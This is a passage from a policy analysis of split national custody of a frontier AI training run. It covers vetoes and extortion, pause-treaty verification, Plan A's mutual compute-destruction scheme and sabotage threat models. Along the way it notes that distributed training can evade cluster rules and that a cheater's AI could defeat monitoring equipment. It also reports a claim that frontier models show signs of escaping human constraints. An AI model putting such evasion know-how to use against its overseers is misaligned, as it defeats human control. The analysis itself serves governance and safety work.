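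In December 2025, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed to let the other EU members borrow €90 billion for Ukraine, provided they did not have to take part themselves. Then a Russian strike damaged a pumping station in Ukraine and cut off the Russian oil that Hungary and Slovakia import. Hungary accused Ukraine of delaying the repairs and went back on the deal, as Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) reports. According to OSW's *Oil for a loan* (2026), Ukraine was at risk of running out of money as early as June. The oil was flowing again by 22 April. EU ambassadors approved the loan that day, and the EU completed the formalities the next day.

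Hungary was exempt from paying for the loan, so it gave up nothing by using its veto to delay it. Ukraine may have been bargaining too. OSW notes that Ukraine refused to let outside observers assess the damage, and that the oil began flowing again just after Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost an election.

OSW expected the next prime minister, Péter Magyar, to stop using the veto as a bargaining tool. But *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) reports that in November Hungary was again one of three countries whose vetoes were holding up money for Ukraine, this time a €45 billion loan. Disagreement among the members about who should pay also held up the loan.

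The EU's freeze on the Russian central bank's assets is an even closer parallel to a training run. From 2022, all 27 members had to renew the freeze every six months or it would lapse. In December 2025, the EU ended this recurring risk by moving the freeze to an emergency article of its treaty that requires only a qualified majority (Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU*, 2025). The freeze now continues until such a majority votes to end it. Kreilinger warns that a court could annul the measure and that governments which opposed it might retaliate by vetoing something else. Germany is nevertheless seeking another change in the voting rules, to protect aid to Ukraine from French vetoes if Le Pen becomes president (Euronews' *Germany has a bold plan to lock in EU support for Ukraine*, 2026).

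The old freeze was a default-stop design that lapsed unless every party agreed to continue it, which gave each party two chances a year to bargain. A training run with weekly renewals would give its custodians about 13 chances in 90 days. Weekly renewal is therefore tolerable only if the run can continue without the approval of one or two custodians.

### Two halves of a chipmaker

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, and operations in both countries. The two companies have been fighting over control of Nexperia since 2025. Wingtech has lost that control, and officials appointed by an Amsterdam court now oversee the business. In September 2026, a court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets in China. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) describes the freeze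 as "fresh leverage" for Wingtech. Nexperia said its daily operations would not suffer (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). Wingtech was also seeking 8 billion yuan in damages (China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026).

Nexperia answered in November with a $2 billion claim. It alleges that Wingtech and others built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects all the allegations (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A week later, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect in China, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Wingtech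 to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

The fight has been expensive for Wingtech, whose shares had lost more than 70% of their value in 2026 by mid-November (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). The officials in charge of Nexperia are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). A sale might end the dispute, but agreeing on a price is much harder during a lawsuit than before one.

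The members of a joint training run could be in the same position, with each government's courts controlling the site on its territory. They should agree beforehand on one arbitration panel and deposit money in a country that hosts no site, so that the panel can award it without any host's help.

### Remedies and their side effects

A halt that expires is worth much less to an extortionist. Under the same even split, a custodian that can stop the run alone for 72 hours might get $0.6 billion for lifting the halt early. It could halt the run again the next week, so a repeat should require new evidence or a second custodian's support. The drawback is that training may resume when only one custodian has recognised a real danger.

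Written reasons give the other members something to check, but an ordinary court may refuse to check them. Hungary challenged a committee that had excluded it from a vote on military aid to Ukraine because Hungary had abstained on an earlier decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026) dismissed the case because the judges had no jurisdiction over political or strategic choices in foreign policy. A court could refuse to review a national security halt for the same reason. The treaty should therefore create its own technical panel and set it a deadline. The panel should decide only whether the evidence reasonably supports an alarm, because it can't read a government's motives and may need weeks to establish whether the model is dangerous.

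The treaty could also require a member that calls a halt to deposit a bond, which it loses if the panel finds the alarm groundless. Suppose the panel rejects 70% of bargaining moves and 10% of sincere alarms. The bond would then have to be about $860 million to cancel out a gain of $0.6 billion from bargaining. A sincere custodian would lose $86 million on average each time it raised an alarm, so New Zealand might well keep quiet about a mere suspicion.

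It would be better to choose a restriction that a sincere objector would hardly mind. A member that halts the joint run could have to stop similar training at home for as long as the halt lasts. A member that stops paying for the run should also lose its vote on continuing, but keep the right to raise an alarm. Together, these rules would prevent a member from having both an exemption and a veto, as Hungary did with the loan.

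The EU has put pressure on Hungary through matters outside the dispute. Nguyen (2025) recommends that the EU continue to withhold funds from Hungary over violations of the rule of law. These funds came to about €22 billion at the time, or about 11% of Hungary's yearly output. FIIA, a Finnish research institute, finds that firm pressure from key governments has repeatedly persuaded Hungary to drop vetoes. An AI project should be reluctant to copy this, because such pressure would work just as well on a small country with a sincere objection.

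Compensation is useful if the treaty sets it before anyone halts the run. A common fund could pay the hosts for idle staff and unused electricity during a halt, which would give them less reason to resist one. The treaty should forbid payments for lifting a halt, although members could disguise them.

A buy-out clause lets the project part with a member that no longer wants to cooperate. The price should be what the member has paid in plus fixed interest, since a share of the $80 billion would reward it for leaving at the worst moment. The members could pay this into a neutral account and release it once inspectors confirm that the country has handed over its equipment and key share. But a majority could also use the clause to get rid of a member that objects for good reasons. The members should therefore be barred from using it while the panel is reviewing that member's halt, and the seat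 should go to another country so that there are still nine custodians.

Spare sites reduce what a single host can threaten. With nine equal sites, a tenth would add 11% to the hardware and remove nearly all of the 5.6-day delay one host could cause. The spare site could run finished models until the project needed it. But it would be one more place from which someone could steal the model, and its chips would need the same licences as the others so that it could not keep training during a halt. If one host had half the chips, enough spares to replace them would add 50% to the hardware, so the treaty should limit each host's share instead.

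The most useful remedy is to separate the right to stop the run from the right to set the terms for resuming it. A custodian that halts the run would get a delay and an investigation, but no more say than any other custodian over what happens next. If the treaty already lists the conditions for resuming, the custodian will have very little to offer in exchange for concessions.

That still leaves four custodians who could block resumption under a six-of-nine rule by refusing to vote for it. The treaty could require them to name the condition that the project hasn't met. If the panel found that the project had met every condition, the number of votes needed to resume could drop from six to five. The four hold-outs would then need a fifth custodian to keep the project halted. This would make it a little easier to overturn a halt wrongly, but resuming would still take a majority.

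### Telling a sincere objection from a bargaining move

The best clue to whether a halt is extortion is what would persuade the custodian to lift it. If the custodian is worried about the model, a convincing test by an independent team should be enough, even if it gets nothing else. Hungary, by contrast, lifted its veto on the loan when the oil returned. Sharing its evidence or halting similar work of its own also counts in a custodian's favour. Timing is a poor clue, because a model tends to be most dangerous late in training, when the members also have the most to lose from a delay.

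All of this is hard to turn into a rule. Euronews (2026) points out that the EU has no formal safeguard for distinguishing a legitimate veto from one that a government uses as leverage on another issue, and that governments present every veto as a defence of their sovereignty. Similarly, custodians who used a veto to demand money would presumably claim to be acting for safety.

It can be hard to prove that a government gave up its veto in exchange for money, even when the timing is suspicious. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AG*, the European Commission decided on 13 December 2023 to release about €10.2 billion to Hungary, and the decision remained unpublished. The next day, Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. Members of the European Parliament suspected that the money had bought his cooperation (Euronews, 2026), and the Parliament sued.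 The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) recommends annulling the decision because Hungary had not met all the conditions and the Commission had not explained why it was paying anyway. But the Advocate General, whose opinion does not bind the court, found too little support for the claim that the Commission had misused its powers.

This is another reason to set in advance the conditions for resuming the run, since it is much easier to show that the project ignored a condition than to show that two governments made a secret bargain.

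Some requests could serve both safety and extortion. A country might ask to test the halted model on its own machines, which could be a good way to find the fault but would also give it a copy of the weights. The other countries can offer a substitute that addresses only the safety concern, such as a test at a neutral site by experts the country chooses. If the country refuses without a technical reason, it probably wanted the weights.

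A country might also ask for six more months. The delay would give its scientists time to study the model and its companies time to catch up, and its ministers may disagree about which they want more. The other custodians can't separate these two motives by offering a substitute, so they have to vote on whether the evidence justifies the wait.

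## Fit split custody to an agreement to pause AI development

In a pause agreement, states promise one another to stop or limit frontier AI training everywhere, rather than halt a single project, and they then have to check that nobody carries on. If a run is split over several countries, more governments have to keep the promise, but more also have people on site who might notice if somebody broke it.

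### More governments to bind

Splitting a training run among several countries makes departures from a pause agreement more frequent, but each departure removes less computing power from the pause. Suppose that each government has a 5% chance per year of leaving. If one country hosts the entire run, there is a 5% chance that the whole run escapes the pause within a year. With three equal hosts that decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 14%, and with nine it is 37%. But each government that leaves takes only its own chips, so the share of the computing power that escapes is 5% on average in all three cases.

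Partial failures are easier to tolerate if a host that leaves would need a long time to finish training alone. With 90 days of training left, a host with a ninth of the chips would need 810 days, so the others would have time to put pressure on it. They would have far less time if the pause agreement set a low limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Under the paper's assumptions about efficiency, 100,000 H100s would pass that limit in under three hours. Each of nine sites in a frontier run could easily have that many.

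A government can also sign the agreement but fail to enforce it, for instance because a court sides with the site's operator. Before the run starts, each member of the project should therefore pass a law that lets it shut down its own site.

The sites of a joint run are easy to count as long as they are big. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, as better methods reduce the hardware a dangerous run needs. Satellites and other methods can still find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

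That figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but they still expect about a million chips to go uncounted.

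A joint project can avoid adding to this problem by fixing its list of sites in the treaty and setting a minimum size for each. The software is harder to deal with. A split project has to build and maintain programs that train one model across distant sites, and the same programs would help anyone trying to evade a pause. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research into distributed training that would let anyone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The members would presumably need an exemption to improve their own synchroniser, and might have to keep the improvements secret in return.

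Rahman and other researchers found in 2026 that developers could use distributed training to evade rules that apply only to large computing clusters. To counter this, Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and limits on both the memory and computing power of clusters outside the monitoring system. Several of these measures are easier for a joint project than for a lone government. The members can keep one register of chip serial numbers and compare it with each site's deliveries and invoices, so a host that diverted chips would have to falsify records that other countries also hold to hide the diversion.

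The agreement's definitions need similar care. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Google's run across four American regions used slower links, so a definition based only on location and bandwidth could have treated each region as a separate cluster. The agreement should also limit the total operations across all sites. Otherwise, three sites could each stay just under the limit and jointly train a model with almost three times the permitted computation.

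### What a host can see

A host government has an advantage over a foreign inspector because it controls access to the building and can question the operator under its own law, but it still sees only part of the run.

| | What the host can learn | What it can't learn from this |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The site's load at every hour, and whether the site has stopped | Whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, unless it adds finer sensors |
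| Chips | Their number, type and serial numbers, and every delivery or removal | Whether another country has undeclared chips |
| Traffic | When the site exchanges updates, and how much data it sends | The content, if the operator encrypts it, or anything that leaves on a drive |
| Declared workloads | The code, data and schedule that the operator reports | Work that the operator left out of its report |
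| The model | What it can do as of the last merge, if the site has a full copy | What other hosts do with their copies |

Data parallelism is the better choice on the last row. If the members agreed to stop at a certain level of ability, Canada, Norway and Japan could each test the merged model to see whether it had passed that level. When the members divide the model's layers among countries, no host can run these tests alone. Dividing the layers protects the weights from a host best but is the worst arrangement for independent monitoring, so a project that chooses it needs a neutral place where inspectors can assemble and test the model.

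Inspectors can also check reported work by repeating some of it. In a DiLoCo run, every site starts each stretch between merges from the same weights. If the operator records the data and settings, an inspector can repeat a stretch on other chips and see whether the result matches the update the site sent, apart from rounding differences. A 90-day run that merges every 38 minutes has about 3,400 stretches per site. If an operator falsified 10% of them, an inspector who repeated 34 chosen at random would catch at least one false report 97% of the time. Repeating stretches doesn't detect work on chips the operator never declared, so the inspector also has to count the chips.

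Whether anyone reports a violation depends on who commits it. If Norway keeps its site running during a pause, Canada and Japan will notice the missing acknowledgement and have good reason to complain. If an operator cheats without its government's knowledge, that government may well report it. But if all three governments want to finish the run, nobody in the project has a reason to report it. Mutual monitoring therefore does much less to protect outsiders than to protect the members from one another. An agreement with outsiders should put inspectors from at least one non-member state at every site and let any custodian report to them directly, without asking the project's leadership.

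### Neighbours inspecting neighbours

Brazil and Argentina have relied on mutual nuclear inspections since the early 1990s. Under military rule, both had developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each suspected that the other wanted a bomb. After civilian governments took over, Brazil's president visited Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentina's president visited Brazil's the following year. In 1991, the two countries founded ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other can suspend or end it.

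Argentina and Brazil also signed an agreement with the IAEA so that the rest of the world would not have to rely on ABACC alone. IAEA inspectors work alongside ABACC's but reach their own conclusions. A joint AI project should also have independent outside inspectors, since outsiders would likewise worry that the partners were colluding.

Brazil also showed that a country can keep some secrets and still accept inspection. In 2004, it refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende, citing industrial secrets. The compromise let inspectors check the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, which stayed hidden behind panels. Inspectors mainly need to know how much uranium enters and leaves and how enriched it is. Similarly, a member that doesn't want foreigners to read its training code could still let them measure power, count chips and record traffic volume.

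ABACC is encouraging evidence, but from a fairly easy case. The two countries had already decided to end their rivalry, and neither was in a hurry to finish anything. As far as is publicly known, ABACC has also never caught a serious violation, so nobody knows how its inspectors or the two governments would respond to one.

Urenco is closer to a joint training run because its partners share a valuable technology as well as inspecting it. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The company runs enrichment plants in all three countries, and a joint committee of the governments supervises sensitive matters such as safeguards, secrecy and technology transfers. The committee's decisions must be unanimous, so any one of the governments can block a transfer. This rule suits a pause well because the governments can't take a dangerous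 step unless they all agree.

The vetoes held by Urenco's three governments did not prevent theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and left for Pakistan in 1975, where the designs became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. Model weights are easier to copy than those documents were. When Urenco later built a plant in New Mexico, the centrifuges arrived as sealed units whose design the plant's operators are not allowed to see. A training project could treat its chips and software in much the same way at sites that only need to run them.

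Urenco's vetoes were also part of the reason West Germany decided to build an enrichment plant on its own soil, at Gronau. In the late 1970s, Dutch politicians had held up a contract to supply Brazil because they wanted stricter controls on plutonium. A member of an AI project may likewise build another site at home if it loses patience with its partners' objections. The pause agreement should require members to declare any such site before construction begins.

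Both nuclear arrangements depended on inspectors getting in quickly. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge plants agreed to let the IAEA visit the centrifuge halls at short notice, normally within two hours of a request. That was fast enough to catch a plant rearranging its pipes to make bomb-grade uranium. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. At the efficiency they assume, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform four times their limit of 10²⁴ operations in that time, so these visits would have to supplement permanent monitoring rather than replace it.

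### Plan A puts each country's chips within its rival's reach

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario showing what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but is not listed as an author, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies can design or make them. They find existing chips through customer records and the size of the data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other country may audit. The plan estimates that the governments would locate 98.5% of all chips this way, and that a government that secretly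 kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

Companies keep training models at the licensed sites, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to build safer ones. Meanwhile, the world deliberately keeps adding chips, because the authors think it is safer to make AI more capable with more hardware than with more efficient but less understandable methods.

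The extra hardware becomes dangerous if the deal collapses, as Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). In the scenario, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

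These numbers depend heavily on the estimate for a tenfold change. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives a best guess of a factor of six, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 3.5 and 8. Across that range, the explosion would last between 6 and 30 days over a 100-fold increase. If governments took ten days to vote on a halt, as in the bad case for the nine founders, the explosion could already be over, or a third of the way through, by the time they decided.

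The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China. China builds in Canada, and its chips depend on messages from the United States. If either government finds that the other has broken the deal, it stops sending messages and destroys the other's data centres. Each side also stores some chips out of its rival's reach, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal. The arrangement is meant to return both countries to their starting point if the deal collapses, so that neither gains.

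Custody of each site is therefore split three ways. An American data centre has an American owner, a Mongolian host and a Chinese government that can switch it off. The stop threshold is one, because China can stop the American chips without anyone else's agreement. That makes stopping very easy, but China could also use the threat of a shutdown for extortion.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work in practice. A cheat might use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. By the time its rival noticed, the cheat could have copied the weights and research results elsewhere. It might also have prepared troops to defend the data centres, or disabled the switches in the chips.

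The biggest problem is that the rival might decide not to act. In nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Here, the same fear would keep China from destroying the American data centres when the plan needs it to, since it would lose its own. China would have to choose between certain economic ruin and joining a race that it might still hope to win. It would destroy the data centres only if its leaders were still convinced that the race was intolerably dangerous, and later leaders might not be. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but also the last human check on a false alarm.

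The arrangement also works less well with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it could put some data centres near the United States and some near China, but then neither could destroy all of them. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones near China, and China and Europe might cheat together. The "continue" messages avoid this problem because a chip can require messages from two rivals at once, while a building can stand near only one. But the messages have to expire quickly, because a licence valid for two days wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion that takes 14 hours.

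Canada and Mongolia get little say in the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that it treats them as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests. Alexander describes the other countries as observers that don't really vote and receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return. Yet Canada would host most of China's computing power, so it could demand a better deal, refuse to let the Americans bomb its territory, or take over the sites. The treaty should specify what a host must do, and must allow, when the US or China declares a violation.

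Another way to remove the danger is to stop adding chips. Davidson leans toward limiting hardware at first and improving the software slowly, because governments can add chips later but are unlikely to agree to destroy ones they have paid for. *Suggestions For Further Work* accepts that a version of the plan that limited computing power would be easier to enforce in some respects. The case for limiting chips is stronger for a joint run, because a member that leaves can do less with a smaller site.

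### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Plan A explains at length how each government could monitor the other and destroy its chips, but says very little about how they would settle a disagreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the plan is only half of a deal. It uses an example from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because nobody could fully test such a system before releasing it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

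According to the critic, a treaty should narrow the range of possible outcomes so that the stronger side can't impose its will. Without rules, neither government knows what would happen between the first complaint and the destruction of much of its economy. The critic doubts that the rules are missing by accident, since any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen well. They would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author argued that even without it, open research and the mutual threat would be a clear improvement on today's secret race between the companies.

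The critic answered that the lack of structure would deter governments from signing. They would exchange a vague risk from AI for a definite one, since a rival could switch off their economy for reasons unrelated to AI. An unstable leader might do so on impulse, or a country that depended less on AI might do so to gain an advantage. Nuclear deterrence has radar stations that can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas warnings about AI would come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

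The plan probably does beat an unregulated race, but that doesn't answer the point about signing. Two governments can adopt a rule that favours neither of them if they agree in advance on what happens when they disagree. Under the UN sanctions snapback for Iran, for example, sanctions relief ended unless the Security Council voted to continue it. For AI, the rule could be that a disputed method stays banned at every licensed site until both governments approve it. In the 2031 example, the Chinese company would wait, and the president would not need to threaten anyone. Either government could abuse the rule to hold back the other's companies, but its own companies couldn't use the method either.

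### The MIRI draft gathers chips where inspectors can watch them

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI contains a rule much like this. The treaty would keep the world well below the frontier, possibly for decades. Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal. Developers need approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and may use only methods on an official list. A technical body maintains the list, but the United States and China, the first two members of an executive council, can each veto its decisions, so either government can keep a new method off the list.

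The draft agreement relies on consolidating chips. Within 120 days, every country must declare all clusters of more than 16 H100s and place them in monitored facilities. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters may have to move them into bigger sites and use them remotely. Governments must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, update their registers at least every 90 days, and consolidate further if the technical body asks. If inspectors can't confirm what a site is doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

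Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one requires such consolidation. They treat consolidation as the basis of control because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. A run with three or nine large sites fits this approach reasonably well. It needs more inspectors than a single campus would, but far fewer than thousands of small clusters would.

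The approval rule fits split custody less well. Before a monitored run can start, American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must both give written approval. If the run has sites in Canada, Norway and Japan, the treaty has to state whether one approval covers all three. The draft allows the council to add members, but none of the hosts would have a vote at first, so they would also have to accept that two outside powers decide whether their project may begin.

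The draft has a more serious gap once training is under way. The technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour, but each council member can veto the body's decisions. Read literally, this lets the United States cancel a pause in an American run. Either power could therefore keep a run going alone, even though starting one requires both powers' consent. Making the inspectors' approval expire, for example every week, would be safer because either power could then end a run by withholding its signature.

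Emergency changes to the rules are better protected. The head of the technical body can immediately lower the limit on computation, lower the size at which clusters must be monitored, or extend the list of restricted research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the whole council approves them.

This treaty would prohibit a joint project from doing a frontier training run unless the technical body granted an exemption and neither power vetoed it. But Scher and colleagues name a cautious, globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the restrictions. Split custody might therefore be more useful at the end of a long pause than during it.

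| | Plan A | MIRI draft | Joint run, six of nine to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Mongolia for American chips, Canada for Chinese ones | Declared sites, mostly where they already are | A few large sites in member countries |
| Who can stop training | The rival power | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes its order | Any four custodians |
| Disagreement over a new method | The governments bargain | The method stays off the list | Training ends unless six agree |
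| Who watches | The rival's auditors, and the public through open research | Inspectors, with the United States and China also checking independently | The custodians, plus outsiders if the treaty admits them |

### Where the politics stands

When a conference published their proposal in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. Plan A puts the chance that something like its plan will happen at 5% to 20%.

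Some of the pressure for a slowdown has come from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published a letter in July 2026, and in September the heads of several leading laboratories publicly supported slowing down. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support was an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, a lawsuit like this makes a pause that companies agree on themselves riskier than one that governments order.

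The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, are not close to ordering a pause. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November the American president told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". China's tone has become more worried. In the same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay weakens the argument that China would never discuss the subject, though it is not a negotiating position.

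Britain has made the most concrete diplomatic offer. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In early December, Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI.

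As announced, the compact would not limit training or give anyone the power to halt it. But its provisions on disclosure and independent checks could help a joint project. The hosts could agree to report incidents at their own sites to the other signatories and to admit outside inspectors. Brazil and Argentina took a smaller first step, when each president showed the other around an enrichment plant.

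## Judge whether outside states could still stop the run by force

An outside government with no vote in the project and no pause agreement to invoke might still try to stop the run by sabotaging or attacking it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They expect it to restrain any country that races for superintelligence, but say they are not advocating attacks. Splitting a run across several countries weakens the threat in some ways and strengthens it in others.

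### Why rivals might sabotage a frontier project

A country that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate all others, including those with nuclear weapons. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. They also have the means, since frontier training needs huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. A government that understands this will expect its rivals to disable such a project, and may prefer to negotiate limits.

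Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible measures as a ladder of escalation: espionage, covert sabotage that can pass for ordinary faults in a training run, open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant, physical attacks, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Rivals should know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war.

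They also advise countries to leave their AI sites vulnerable. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. Burying a frontier data centre to protect it would multiply its construction time by three to five and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They also recommend that large data centres be far from cities, as missile silos were, and open to inspection, so that nobody attacks one that only serves consumers. The paper mentions a joint off-switch as a longer-term, multilateral form of sabotage.

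A run with sites in nine countries is a very different target from the paper's main example of a provocative project, an American "Manhattan Project" in a desert compound that China could easily watch by satellite.

### Easier to spy on, harder to bomb

| Step on the ladder | Effect of splitting the run |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Easier, because there are more sites and staff, and the least secure site is enough |
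| Theft of the weights | Easier if every site has a full copy; harder if the members divide the layers |
| Covert sabotage | Uncertain: bad work from one site can reach the others at the next merge, but more teams may notice it |
| Open cyberattack | Harder if the sites use different equipment; hardly harder if all of them share one weakness |
| Physical attack | Harder, with more targets in more countries |
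| Threats against other assets | Easier if a few frightened custodians can halt the run |

As the last row shows, an outsider could also stop the run by persuading custodians. Under a six-of-nine rule for continuing, it would have to persuade four of them to withhold consent. If any two custodians can order a stop, it would have to persuade only two, and it would presumably start with the smallest or most exposed members. This is far better than an air raid if the run is dangerous, but if the run is safe, it is another form of extortion, which the rules against hold-up inside the project don't cover.

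A physical attack on a split run also brings in more countries, but how much this deters an attacker depends on which countries they are. Canada and Norway belong to NATO, and Japan has its own defence treaty with the United States, so an attack on any of the three sites risks war with the United States. The same is true of nearly all of Forethought's nine founding countries. The first strike already carries most of that risk, so spreading the sites among these allies deters an attacker less than the number of countries suggests. If the hosts were Norway, India and Indonesia, each strike on another host would give the attacker a new enemy.

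Alliance guarantees are also vaguer than they sound. NATO's treaty lets each ally choose the action it considers necessary in response to an armed attack, and the alliance decides case by case whether a cyberattack counts as one. The guarantees are therefore weakest on the lower steps of the escalation ladder, where a split run is already easier to reach.

### How many sites must an attacker disable?

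Suppose a run has nine equal sites in nine countries and can survive on any four, so an attacker has to disable six. Suppose also that each attempt to disable a site succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the attacker targets only six sites, every attempt has to succeed, and the chance of that is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The chance of disabling at least six rises to 58% if the attacker targets seven sites, 80% with eight, and 91% with all nine.

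The attacker would have an 80% chance of disabling a single campus with one attempt, but would have to attack eight countries to get the same chance against the split run. In this example, an attack on the split run could still succeed, but a reasonable chance of success would be extremely hard to achieve.

The result depends heavily on how many sites the run needs. The last column of the table assumes defenders are on alert and only half of the attempts succeed.

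| Sites the run needs | Sites to disable | Chance if all nine are attacked, at 0.8 each | At 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 91% | 25% |
| 7 | 3 | 99.97% | 91% |
| 9 | 1 | Over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The top row shows the usual setting in Google's experiments, where training could continue with only one group of chips. The bottom row shows a run in which the members have divided the model's layers among nine countries with no spare copies, so an outsider can stop it by disabling whichever site is easiest to reach.

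The attempts may not be independent. If all nine sites run the same software, a cyberattack that exploits a flaw in it may work at all of them or none. The chance of stopping the run is then 80% in every row, and the split adds no protection against that attack.

It is also unclear what "can survive on four" means. If four is only a setting in the synchroniser, the operators of three surviving sites can change it and continue training. With 90 days of training left, they would finish in 270 days, so disabling sites in six countries would gain the attacker 180 days. If the run were on a single campus, disabling that campus for six months would cause the same delay, after which the operator would resume from a checkpoint. The real minimum is the number of sites below which finishing would take so long that the members would give up.

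### What drones did to Amazon's data centres

Six months is a realistic figure for the damage to a struck site, and possibly too low. In early March 2026, soon after the United States began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Kahn (2026) reported that the attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. According to Fortune (2026), AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

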